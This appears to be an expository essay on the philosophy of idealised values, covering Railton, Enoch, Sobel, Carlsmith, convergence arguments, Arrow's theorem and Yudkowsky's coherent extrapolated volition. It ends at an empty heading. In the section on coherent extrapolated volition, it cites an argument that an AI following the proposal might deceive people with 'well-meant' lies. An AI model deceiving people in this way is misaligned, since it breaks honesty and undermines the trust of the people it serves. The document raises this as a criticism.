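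People can learn about their interests without reflecting. In Railton's story, Lonnie is ill abroad, gives in to his craving for milk and feels much worse. He then notices a familiar 7-Up sign, buys some, drinks more that night and wakes up feeling much better. After a few similar trips, he comes to want clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad and to dislike the idea of milk, though he may still not know that the problem was dehydration.

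Railton thinks something like this must happen fairly often, because creatures whose wants never adjusted to their needs would not have survived for long. But the process depends on having the right experiences and noticing their results. In his view, people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. He predicts that people will usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do, and will improve with experience, though he doesn't claim to have confirmed these predictions.

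This is about as clear a model as anyone has of how a person could partly know their values. Lonnie's good does not depend on his opinion, or even on whether he has good reason to hold it, but he can still correct that opinion through experience. But the part he can learn may be small. He needs only one fact to see that he would want to avoid the milk. We have to extrapolate much further to say what Marta would want if she knew *everything* about herself and every life open to her, and four months at home don't support that conclusion very well. Critics of these theories often object that nobody could know much about what such a highly idealised person would want.

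### Enoch's watch

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what entitles subjectivists to idealise in the first place. His argument has six steps:

1. Subjectivists think a person's responses make things valuable, and do not just track value that was already there.
2. The considerations that lead people to subjectivism are about actual responses.
3. So a subjectivist who gives authority to idealised responses needs a special reason for doing so.
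4. The natural reason for improving a procedure is to make it track an independent truth more reliably, which subjectivists can't say.
5. The other reasons on offer don't work either.
6. So the idealising is ad hoc, a patch for a theory that would otherwise give bad results.

People who want to know the time make sure their watch has a working battery, because a watch with a flat battery shows the wrong time. But if the time simply were whatever the watch showed, then when the watch stopped at ten past four, it would stay ten past four, and a new battery wouldn't make the reading any more correct. Similarly, if a person's responses are what make things valuable, it is unclear what an uninformed response gets wrong.

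Enoch supports step 2 by pointing to the aims of leading subjectivists. Railton wanted a person's good to be something that suits or engages that person, and the philosopher Bernard Williams wanted reasons to be able to explain what people do. According to Enoch, both aims concern people as they are, and Railton and Williams turned to idealised people only because actual desires gave the wrong answers.

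One defence of idealised theories, which base a person's values on what they would want after ideal reflection, is that they match our judgements about cases much better than theories based on actual desires. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but many different theories could match the same judgements, and he thinks a good theory needs further support. Lewis suggested another defence, that idealising just describes what people already do, since someone who is unsure whether an option is good for them tries to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that value is independent of them and that imagining the option helps them see its value.

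He leaves subjectivists one reply, which is that ordinary thinking about value is confused and their theory is a replacement that keeps as much of it as possible. This is a large concession because, as Sobel points out, Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories more or less in this spirit. But if the theory replaces the ordinary question about value with a better one, it doesn't answer the question Marta's brother was asking.

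### Sobel's reply

Sobel thinks subjectivists have always had a good and obvious reason to idealise, which is that an informed person knows what an option would really be like. Someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, believing it is gin, does in a sense want what is in the glass, but only because of his mistake. The woman who longs for her sweetheart is in a similar position, because the marriage she pictures isn't available. If things are good for people because they want them, it matters whether they want the thing as it is or as they falsely imagine it.

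On this reply, the comparison with the watch is partly right. Idealising helps a person see an independent fact, but that fact is about what the marriage would be like, and not yet about its value.

Sobel illustrates this with a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have the taster clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They can do this without knowing or caring which flavour will win. Their precautions have a clear purpose even if no flavour is her favourite independently of what she likes.

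He also rejects step 2. If he would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, he doesn't find the claim that it suits him alienating, even though he doesn't want any now. Visitors to an unfamiliar town ask local people where to eat, and they don't regard the desires they form from the answer as a threat to who they are. Williams said only that reasons must be *capable* of motivating people. If reasons had to motivate people as they actually are, nobody could ever fail to be moved by a reason they had.

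A sceptic could say that the ice cream test is only about means. The taster already wanted a flavour she would enjoy, and she uses the test to find out which one that is. Donald Hubin based a rival theory on this thought. He gives authority only to people's actual desires for things for their own sake, and information just helps to satisfy those desires. When someone gets what she thought she wanted and is disappointed, that is a sign she never wanted it for its own sake.

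In Marta's case, Hubin's theory seems simpler and better. Missing the trainees while she was ill would be a sign of what she already cared about, and we don't need to ask what she would want with unlimited knowledge. But Enoch also questions Hubin's theory, asking why some of a person's desires should count and others not.

In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch again criticizes philosophers who privilege some responses over others. His question to Hubin also applies to Sobel. Why should a desire based on false beliefs count for less, if it is still a desire and still moves the person who has it? Sobel's best answer is that a theory would be ad hoc if it favoured desires with a *weaker* connection to their objects. That seems right. If X is good for someone because they want X, a mistake about what X is surely matters.

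### The comparison with colour

Another reply compares value to colour. Suppose that being red is just a matter of looking red to people. A red car that looks brownish under a yellow street lamp is still red, because its colour depends on how it looks to people with ordinary eyesight in ordinary light. This restriction rules out some actual responses without assuming that redness is independent of how things look, so perhaps restricting the responses that determine value doesn't assume independent value either.

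Defenders of this reply can also question Enoch's account of ordinary thinking. When people try to imagine an option more fully, they believe they could be getting it wrong. It doesn't follow that they believe in values independent of all attitudes, since an idealising theory also allows for mistakes.

The comparison with colour shows that a fact can depend on some responses without depending on all of them. It helps less in choosing which responses count. People often see cars in daylight, and anyone who doubts a car's colour at night can check it in the morning. People can't check their values this way, because nobody has been in the ideal conditions for reflection, and philosophers describe those conditions differently.

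### How much idealising the replies justify

Sobel's argument supports giving people accurate and vivid information about their options, but not every improvement that philosophers have proposed. It explains why the man with the robot puppy should find out that it's a robot. But the traveller with circular preferences might already know all three cities well, and the woman who wishes she didn't want her colleague to suffer may already have an accurate picture of the suffering. Removing their conflicts needs some other justification, and so does the coherence that Smith requires of his adviser.

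Sobel later gave a broader test, which requires the process of idealisation to reveal a person's "genuine concerns". The process must not favour certain goods from the start. It also can't be arbitrary, which rules out a theory that privileges whatever people want on Tuesdays or while taking heroin. This test seems sensible, but it suggests that the concerns existed before any idealisation and that the process would be a way of finding out about them. A subjectivist could accept this, because the process would still uncover facts about the person's attitudes, but the hypothetical reflection would no longer make those facts true.

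Railton similarly holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, which Lonnie-Plus's wishes merely reflect. He compares this with radioactive decay. If there is a one in five chance that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate, a perfectly informed physicist will be 20% confident that it will. The laws of physics and the state of the sample explain the physicist's confidence, which doesn't itself explain the chance.

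On this version, Enoch's natural reason for idealising applies after all, since Lonnie-Plus is a means of detecting facts about Lonnie. But Lonnie's craving for milk also rests on facts about his body and circumstances. Railton takes the relevant facts to be those Lonnie-Plus would rely on, so he has to explain why these should determine Lonnie's good when the facts behind the craving should not. His explanation, which is convincing enough for a glass of milk, is that people's actual wants often reflect ignorance or confusion, and that people come to regret them with hindsight.

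Moral convictions are harder to account for in this way. Sobel's reply to Enoch defends subjectivism about what is good for a person, but he doesn't think that a person's own attitudes are a plausible basis for what morality requires of them. Marta's brother could forecast perfectly what it would be like to lie to the patient, and what it would be like for her to hear the truth, and still not know whether he owes her the truth.

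## Whether ideal reflection has a single outcome for one person

Suppose ideal reflection could leave Marta caring most about teaching or most about her garden, depending on what she read first. If her values are whatever she would value after reflecting, as idealising subjectivists hold, then there is no fact about which she values more. Idealising subjectivists therefore need to know whether reflection has one outcome or several.

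Philosophers have examined this question most closely for full-information theories, which base a person's good on what that person would want if they knew everything relevant. The best-known objections date from 1988 to 1995.

### The same facts, presented differently

Brandt's "cognitive psychotherapy" requires people to go over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Velleman (1988) objects in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that there are many ways to present the same facts. The man choosing between a grand piano and a malaria charity could study a table of deaths prevented, or watch a film about the same children. He might want to donate after the film but not after the table. Brandt's demand for vividness favours the film, but it doesn't specify how long the film should be or how often he should watch it.

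Velleman also questions the phrase "if he knew everything". Nobody's brain could hold that much, so the man's mind would have to change first, and many different changes would work. He might want different things depending on whether he gained a larger memory or a mind that never got bored. A theorist can stipulate one change, but then has to explain why the resulting version of the man has the authority to decide what is good for him.

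Brandt required less information than this, limiting it to the science of the person's own day, publicly available evidence and logic. Loeb (1995) objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. For example, a patient in 1800 could have repeatedly reviewed the best medical science of his time and still wanted his doctor to bleed him, in which case bleeding would have been good for him on Brandt's definition.

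### Living every life

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) asks how one person could compare all the lives open to them. He argues that people can't judge some lives without living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

Suppose Marta's ideal adviser has to compare Marta's possible lives as a lawyer, a teacher and a nun. The adviser can't live them all at once, because nobody can have the nun's faith and the lawyer's indifference to religion at the same time. If she lives them in turn and remembers each one, her memories will distort the later lives. In an example from Stephen Campbell's 2006 thesis, John F. Kennedy is assassinated in several of the lives, and the news shocks the adviser only the first time.

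Sobel thinks the most plausible version involves amnesia. The adviser forgets each life before starting the next and gets all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life is different from living it. Someone who suddenly recalls forty years of prayer along with thirty years of litigation doesn't see the prayer as a nun who lived those years saw it.

Sobel also worries that the adviser might go mad, or might find Marta's actual life so limited that she thought Marta would be better off dead. Another worry is that there is a different adviser for each time in Marta's life, and the idealised Marta of 25 may disagree with the idealised Marta of 50.

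The worry about madness seems the weakest, since a theorist can require the adviser to be sane. However, Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author writing as crazy88 point out that an adviser who could stay sane through all this might not be similar enough to Marta to set the standard for her. The worry about memory is harder to answer. Even an adviser who remembers perfectly how prayer felt has to decide how much that feeling should count, and has to decide it from some standpoint. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, Marta might love her Thursday afternoons partly because she has a limited number of them.

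Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, which outlines Sobel's argument and the replies to it, suggests that Sobel demands too much, because an adviser who is allowed to make mistakes doesn't need complete experience. This is a good defence of using an imagined adviser to *estimate* what is good for Marta. But it doesn't much help a subjectivist who thinks the adviser's verdict *makes* things good for her, because then there is no separate fact for the adviser to get wrong.

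Crazy88 and Muehlhauser rely on the same distinction in discussing Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They suggest simulating many versions of a person, who started from different times and developed differently, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. No member needs amnesia, and the voting combines their conflicting voices. But no member has lived all the lives, and if most possible lives would drive the person insane, members chosen at random might produce "a vote by the mad". Crazy88 and Muehlhauser offer the parliament as a way of learning about a person's values, and accept that it may fail as a definition of them.

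Campbell gets agreement by changing the question, asking advisers to rank lives by how satisfying they feel from the inside. He compares the lives in pairs, with two points for a win and one for a tie. If X ties with Y, Y ties with Z, and X beats Z, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. He expects all advisers to reach roughly the same ranking, because how a life feels is a fact about that life. That may be right, but he admits that the most satisfying life open to someone could be a serial killer's, and that most people wouldn't want that life even if they knew this. Advisers could therefore agree completely about how satisfying each life is and still disagree about which one to recommend.

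Sobel called the full-information approach "unworkable", but he didn't give up on subjectivism. In 2016 Sobel published a book in its defence.

### Why listen to the adviser?

Even a single, consistent adviser might have no authority over the person it advises. Rosati (1995) argues in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Norlin's (1995) review of the paper illustrates this with someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends. If the actual person has none, an empathetic adviser's wishes may not matter to them. Similarly, an imaginary chocolate-loving version of someone might want a chocolate pie, but that gives the actual person no reason to order one if they hate chocolate.

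Rosati also doubts that such an adviser is possible. She argues that to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness, the adviser would have to change personality so completely between them that it would have no character of its own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that she shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her objections apply to knowing *everything*, and that she might accept a theory based on what a person can know.

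Others have tried to connect the adviser more closely to the person being advised. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts personal ideals among a person's motivations, so a tactless man who would like to be kinder already has some reason to listen. This doesn't help with a man who has no such ideal. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self can reasonably want the person to want something only if it could reliably convey the information the person would need. That would keep the two connected, but much of what the adviser knows would then have no bearing on its advice.

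Loeb thinks no single theory can satisfy both intuitions, one about what can motivate a person and the other about what they would want if they knew more. The two do seem to conflict, because the more the adviser knows, the less it resembles Marta. If it knows only a little more than she does, its advice may depend on what it learned and when.

### A novel and a friendship

A made-up example shows how the order of experiences could matter. Suppose a woman gives loyalty a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 for none to 1 for as much as possible. Reading a certain novel would halve that weight, and a certain friendship would move it halfway to 1. She ends at 0.625 if the novel comes first and at 0.375 if the friendship does.

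If she reads the novel first, *w* falls to 0.25, and the friendship then raises it to 0.625. If the friendship comes first, *w* rises to 0.75, and the novel then lowers it to 0.375. She has the same two experiences either way, so she is equally well informed, but she ends up with different values depending on the order, which philosophers call path dependence.

If she keeps alternating between the two experiences, *w* never settles on one value. Its value after each friendship approaches 2/3 and its value after each novel approaches 1/3, so the answer depends on when she stops.

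Perhaps the experiences would affect her less each time. Suppose the second reading takes away only a quarter of *w* and the third an eighth, and the friendship's effect weakens in the same way. Then *w* does settle, but at about 0.57 if she started with the novel and about 0.43 if she started with the friendship. Both results are stable, so further repetition would not bring them together.

Order doesn't always matter. If the novel halved the *odds* instead of the weight, and the friendship doubled them, the odds would go from 1:1 to 1:2 and back, or from 1:1 to 2:1 and back. Either way, *w* would return to 0.5. Similarly, the order of independent pieces of evidence about a fixed fact doesn't matter to a careful reasoner. So if novels and friendships give people evidence about a question they were already asking, as Yudkowsky thinks good arguments do, the order should eventually stop mattering.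 If they only change people's values without providing such evidence, the order may continue to matter. Which happens more often is partly a question for psychology.

### Carlsmith's three options

An idealising subjectivist might say that only one of these paths is ideal. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose best guess about metaethics had been idealising subjectivism, asks how anyone could tell which one.

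Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose goal of making paperclips is written in one place in its program. Its designers could give it more knowledge and check that the goal stayed the same, but they could also find out what it values by reading the program, without idealising anything. He doubts that people have their values written down like this. If the result of idealisation is what makes certain values a person's own, a subjectivist can't require idealisation to leave that person's values unchanged.

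To show how far idealisation might go, Carlsmith imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, although it probably isn't conscious. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either this world or a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the same process, but he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong.

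He considers three ways to pick out the right process.

It might be possible to choose a reflection procedure without reference to the person's attitudes. Full information is the most appealing candidate, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn. But path dependence remains a problem, and Carlsmith points out that information may not resolve a person's conflicts. If a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from the facts they know now, it is unclear why more facts would help. Theorists who add empathy, a vivid imagination or a calm mood to the requirements are making value judgements of their own. They could instead borrow standards such as simplicity from science. But the fact that simpler scientific theories often turn out to be true is no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about value.

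A second option is to say that the right process is the one the person now favours. But many people have no settled view about this, and telling them to reflect on it in the best way doesn't help, because they haven't settled which way is best. It is also unclear why a person's wish not to feel spite should outrank the spite, when both are just desires. And if a person's present view of how to reflect sets the standard, that view can't be mistaken. Yet most idealising subjectivists would want to say that someone was mistaken to favour a process that would fix their beliefs for good before they had learned very much.

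The remaining option is to use the process that she would favour if she were idealised, but this is circular unless we already know how to idealise her. We could require that the person who comes out of the process endorse it, but that is far too easy to satisfy, because a brainwasher who turned her into a fanatical maker of paperclips could also make her endorse the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't help either. If ten copies of her think about each step for a thousand years, we can still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, and whether they would have agreed.

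Carlsmith's objections don't show that all processes are equally good. A subjectivist can reject brainwashing because it ignores what the victim cares about, and Sobel's reason for wanting accurate information still holds. But these considerations leave many candidate processes, and choosing among them seems to require some of the values that the process was supposed to provide.

### How much the outcomes might agree

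Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that the choice of process doesn't matter, because any reasonable process would lead a given person to much the same values. The example with odds shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on the person, and nobody has observed ideal reflection.

Some people think it makes sense to bet on convergence anyway. If the processes agree, a person who ignores them misses out, and if they don't, no outcome is better justified than the others. Gloor objects that this is only a good bet for someone without firm convictions. A person who already cares deeply about something could lose that conviction and end up with whatever values one process happened to produce.

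The computer scientist Paul Christiano prefers to idealise in small steps, with the person at each stage approving the next step. Someone might start by making sure they are safe and well rested, then let that slightly wiser self decide what to do next. This gives some protection against brainwashing, because an early self can refuse to take a dangerous step. It doesn't remove path dependence, since the woman in the example might approve of the novel and then the friendship, or of both in the opposite order. Christiano accepts that different processes could strike different balances between a person's conflicting desires. He also thinks his method quickly becomes less useful once it has dealt with the most obvious problems.

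The most promising reply is that the outcomes need only agree in part. Carlsmith doubts that any remotely plausible idealised version of him would devote itself to eating bricks or torturing cats, so doing so would be a mistake for him whichever version sets the standard. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly argues that a good theory may leave some lives unranked, just as a good definition of baldness leaves some heads unclassified.

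In the example with the novel and the friendship, *w* ends up between about 1/3 and 2/3 if she keeps alternating. Suppose she should visit a sick friend if *w* is above 0.2, lie to her employer for a friend if it is above 0.5, and help a friend hide a murder if it is above 0.9. Then she should make the visit and refuse to help hide the murder. Whether she should lie depends on where she stops, so that question has no answer.

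But this result depends on excluding some ways of reflecting. If she read the novel ten times without seeing her friend, *w* would fall below 0.001, and even the sick visit would no longer be right. Rereading a novel that many times seems like a bad way to reflect, but that is another judgement about which processes count. Partial agreement is only as secure as those judgements. They look fairly secure in the case of torturing cats, and much less so for a close choice between teaching and gardening.

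### Whether people have to create their values

Carlsmith concludes that people can't just discover their values by asking what they would value under other conditions. They partly have to create them, by making choices without trying to match any existing standard. He treats his idealised selves as advisers he can consult, and he decides how far to trust them.

One of his arguments concerns a person who already has full information and believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information. When she asks what she should do, her belief implies that she should do whatever she would do in her current situation. This doesn't help, since she is still trying to decide. Eventually she has to choose without relying on what another version of herself would do.

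The circle arises only for theories based on what people would decide or believe. If the funniest joke is whichever one makes the audience laugh most, the audience doesn't need to work out which joke that is before laughing. Similarly, a fully informed person might just find that she wants something. Carlsmith agrees that theories based on desire may avoid the problem.

The argument from divergence is better, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. If reflection could leave Marta preferring either teaching or her garden, then reflection doesn't settle the matter, but that doesn't mean she has to settle it herself. She could leave the question open, which Gloor thinks people may reasonably do if they understand that they're doing it. If she can do only one of them this Thursday, she could toss a coin without creating a value. Carlsmith thinks creating a value differs from tossing a coin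 because the person isn't indifferent between the options, but he says he hasn't worked out how a choice can be neither arbitrary nor an attempt to meet a standard.

Carlsmith also makes the bolder claim that people could reject their idealised selves even if every process led to the same one. A friend of his worried that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. The friend can do this, just as people can reject a correct proof, but if idealising subjectivism is true and all the processes agree, rejecting his idealised self would be an error. To deny this, Carlsmith needs something like Rosati's argument that an adviser with alien concerns has no authority over the actual person, and that argument would apply even if there were only one possible outcome.

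If Marta decides that teaching will come first, her decision may change what later reflection would find. It might make her less easily swayed by the next thing she reads, so a question that had no answer last year could have one now. She could even be wrong about that answer, if she came to think she had never really made up her mind.

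## Whether different people would come to agree

Even if Marta's decision settled every question about her own values, and her brother's and sister's values were equally settled, the family would still need a rule for combining them. Majority voting, the obvious rule, can fail.

Suppose Marta and her siblings each rank candour, peace and loyalty. Marta's order is candour, peace, loyalty. Her brother's is peace, loyalty, candour, and her sister's is loyalty, candour, peace. If they vote on two values at a time, candour beats peace, peace beats loyalty, and loyalty beats candour, each by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the traveller with her three cities.

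The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule doesn't get rid of the problem. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four reasonable conditions at once. The rule should give a consistent result whatever the individual rankings are, and it should put X above Y if everybody does. Its order for X and Y should depend only on how people order those two, and it shouldn't simply copy one person's ranking.

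*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) cites Arrow's theorem and concludes that humanity is a system of competing goals with no coherent overall objective. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it only rules out a method that meets Arrow's conditions for every possible set of rankings. People's actual rankings might be easier to combine. If Marta's sister came to share Marta's ranking, a majority vote would work. Arrow's conditions also leave out how strongly people care, which many people would want a rule to reflect.

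Nobody would have to choose a rule if people's values came to match, as several philosophers have hoped they would.

### The argument from convergence

If careful reasoners with very different upbringings all ended up with the same values, the simplest explanation might be that they had found the same facts. Police reason the same way when they look for a red van because three witnesses who have never met all described one.

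In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith makes agreement among fully rational people part of what a moral fact is. On his view, someone has a reason to act only if every fully rational person, not just their own fully rational self, would want them to. If fully rational people would still want different things, there would be no such reasons and no moral facts. Smith was optimistic that they would agree, because moral arguments have often brought people to agree and because people can often trace the remaining disagreements to ignorance or prejudice.

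In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit predicts that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. As a moral realist, he treats such agreement as evidence of moral truths and doesn't think it would create them. He accepts that if his prediction were false, it would be much harder to trust anyone's moral beliefs.

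Parfit also tried to show that some of the disagreement is shallower than it looks. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally choose, contractualists ask which principles nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which principles would make things go best if everyone accepted them. He argued that the best versions of these theories support the same principles. Many philosophers aren't persuaded. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that there is currently no list of values that even experts would all accept, but adds that this doesn't prove there are no real values.

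The usual objection to the argument is that people might agree because the same causes shaped their values, rather than because they had all discovered the same fact. Nearly all humans find rotting meat disgusting, and no amount of reflection would change that, but they aren't detecting a disgustingness that blowflies miss. They react alike because they have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history. They might agree about cruelty after ideal reflection for the same sort of reason.

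Some invented numbers show how much this weakens the argument. Suppose someone thinks moral realism is 50% likely. They think human beings have a 90% chance of agreeing after ideal reflection if realism is true and, because of shared biology, a 60% chance if it is false. Learning that people would agree should then raise their confidence in realism only to 60%, while learning that people would not agree should lower it to 20%. On these numbers, the argument is more useful to realism's opponents than to realists.

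Agreement among beings with nothing in common would be better evidence. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) is an essay by Moorhouse and MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future. It suggests that readers who find moral realism confusing can think about it by asking whether aliens and AIs would reach the same views as humans under the right conditions, or whether only beings with similar starting points would.

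The objection is much weaker against a more modest claim about humans alone. If shared biology would lead all humans to the same values, then there is an answer to what humanity values, even if aliens would value something else. That answer would be a fact about everyone's attitudes, just as Marta's love of teaching is a fact about hers.

### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Allan Gibbard (1999) invented the cruel but perfectly consistent Caligula in Egan's argument. This Caligula knows the facts and reasons without error. If such a person is possible, information and consistency are not enough to make all reasoners agree about values.

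Another difficult case is a man Parfit described in 1984, who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will happen on a Tuesday. He chooses a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He knew he would, and he will make the same choice again next week.

Parfit thought it obvious that this man is irrational. Sharon Street disagrees in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She groups him with Caligula and others as "ideally coherent eccentrics" and argues that, if they really are coherent, they aren't making a mistake. They seem mistaken to us because we judge them by values they don't share. As a constructivist, Street thinks a person's reasons come from that person's own values, and nothing in these characters' values gives them a reason to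 change.

Realists reply that consistency is only part of reasoning well. They argue that what agony feels like gives everyone a reason to avoid it on any day of the week, so a man who ignores it on some days fails to see a reason he has, even if his preferences are consistent. They think Caligula also fails to see a reason he has, because other people's agony matters too.

This may be true, but it weakens the argument from convergence. If anyone who isn't moved by future agony is for that reason a bad reasoner, then all good reasoners agree about agony by definition, and the realist can no longer use their agreement as evidence for realism.

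A realist could instead find a fault that doesn't depend on pain being bad. The man cares about his future except for one day, and he can't give any reason for the exception. Perhaps ideal reasoners don't make arbitrary distinctions. That might rule him out as an ideal reasoner, but it doesn't rule out Caligula, whose aim is as simple and general as a utilitarian's.

These cases are a bigger problem for Smith's theory than for Parfit's prediction. Parfit's prediction is about real people, and there is no known example of an ideally coherent Caligula. Real sadists tend to be confused, frightened or damaged in ways that reflection might help with. But Smith's theory requires *all* fully rational agents to agree, so if such a Caligula is even possible, Smith must either find an error in Caligula's reasoning or accept that there are no moral facts.

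### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a very powerful AI should do if people only partly know their own values and don't all share the same ones. He proposed that the AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act only where those wishes agree.

In Yudkowsky's first example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A wouldn't help him, because his "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B. In a harder case, Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve. He tells himself he is protecting other people, but really he hates Steve. He believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow it. If he did, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

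For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". The last condition means that it must model how people influence each other, not just how each person thinks alone. That influence may well make agreement more likely, but it would also make the agreement weaker evidence for moral realism, because people would not have reached their views independently.

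Yudkowsky describes three ways in which a person's extrapolated wishes can be unclear:

- "Spread" means that the result is unpredictable. There might be a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow.
- "Muddle" means that the wishes contradict each other. Someone might not want a banana if they had one, but complain if they didn't.
- "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Fred would accept the point about box B at once, but he might find a far more intelligent version of himself incomprehensible.

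Extrapolated wishes are coherent if many people's wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. The strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might cancel out a weak, muddled wish held by 60%. Leaving muddle aside, the two sides would balance if the minority cared six times as much. Counting strength avoids Arrow's theorem, but it requires comparing how much different people care, and it isn't obvious how to do that even within Marta's family.

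The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Where people's wishes conflict, the AI would have little influence. Where the outcome depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, it would leave the options open. If people's wishes were too chaotic overall, it would stop and ask a programmer, or shut itself down. So the proposal doesn't guarantee that every question has a shared answer, and Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was one grand theory of value for everyone to find.

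Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of this before he had finished the essay. He worried that if the AI always had to strike compromises, people would never agree on a better way of settling things, so he made the rules about agreement optional. He kept a starting procedure, meant mainly for finding out what procedure humanity would prefer. He left open whether different starting procedures would all lead to the same final one, so the problem of path dependence also arises for humanity as a whole.

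Two papers from 2026 criticise the proposal from opposite directions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that it still makes the right answer depend on what humanity would want. They argue that people's illusions about themselves often keep them motivated, so idealised humanity might approve of some well-meant deception, and an AI following the proposal would then deceive people. They want honesty to be a fixed limit, regardless of what anyone would want after reflection.

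Yudkowsky could ask what is wrong with a deception that everyone would approve of if they knew more and thought better. A realist can answer that deception is simply wrong. Kazeev and Phan instead defend honesty and accuracy because they help with almost any goal. But a rule justified by its usefulness has exceptions when it stops being useful, and they don't want any exceptions here.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) doubt that there is anything coherent to extrapolate. They don't assume that human flourishing has a single endpoint, and they say that disagreements between reasonable communities don't reliably go away. They would prefer many different communities to shape AI systems according to their own ideas of a good life. But their point about disagreement is about existing communities, whereas Yudkowsky was asking about people who had learned and thought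 far more than anyone has. He also planned for the possibility that those people wouldn't agree.

Carlsmith raises a different concern while discussing the writer C. S. Lewis, who feared that one generation would gain the power to choose the values of all later ones. Extrapolating the wishes of people alive today would still give that power to one generation, however carefully it reflected. Even if they would all come to agree, future people might not have agreed with them.

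### What people agree about now

C. S. Lewis thought that cultures everywhere had recognised much the same moral law, and he collected quotations from around the world to illustrate this. Researchers have since studied the question more systematically.

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) searched ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting other people's property. In 962 cases, an account showed whether people thought the behaviour was morally good or bad, and in 961 of those they thought it was good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

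This much agreement counts against the idea that moral codes vary without limit, though the researchers searched only for behaviour that their theory predicted people would approve of. They also didn't find all seven rules in every society, but a rule may be missing from the record only because the ethnographer was writing about something else.

In the Moral Machine experiment (Awad and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website had to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. The choices varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether they were crossing legally. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, visitors preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

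But the strength of these preferences varied between countries. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three broad groups, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which included Japan and Taiwan. The Southern group, which included much of Latin America, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The players had chosen to take part and were disproportionately young, educated men, so the results are not reliable estimates of what whole countries think.

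The two results are compatible. People can all approve of helping relatives and dividing things fairly, and still disagree about whether to give a job to a cousin. Two societies that accept the same seven values could each rank them in any of 5,040 orders. Even if they ranked them the same way, they could disagree about how much fairness to give up to help a relative.

Agreement about a value can also hide disagreement about what it requires. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. Many of the parents among them presumably hit their children because they believe in looking after their family. Laukkonen and colleagues make a similar point about safety, relationships and a person's control over their own life, which many cultures value but interpret differently.

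Neither study examined what people would value after ideal reflection. The ethnographers recorded what people already believed, and the players chose between pictured car crashes. With more time and information, the Eastern and Southern players might have converged, or the 60 societies might have discovered that they disagreed about bravery. How much people agree today is therefore only weak evidence of how much they would agree after reflection.

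### Why Forethought expects little convergence

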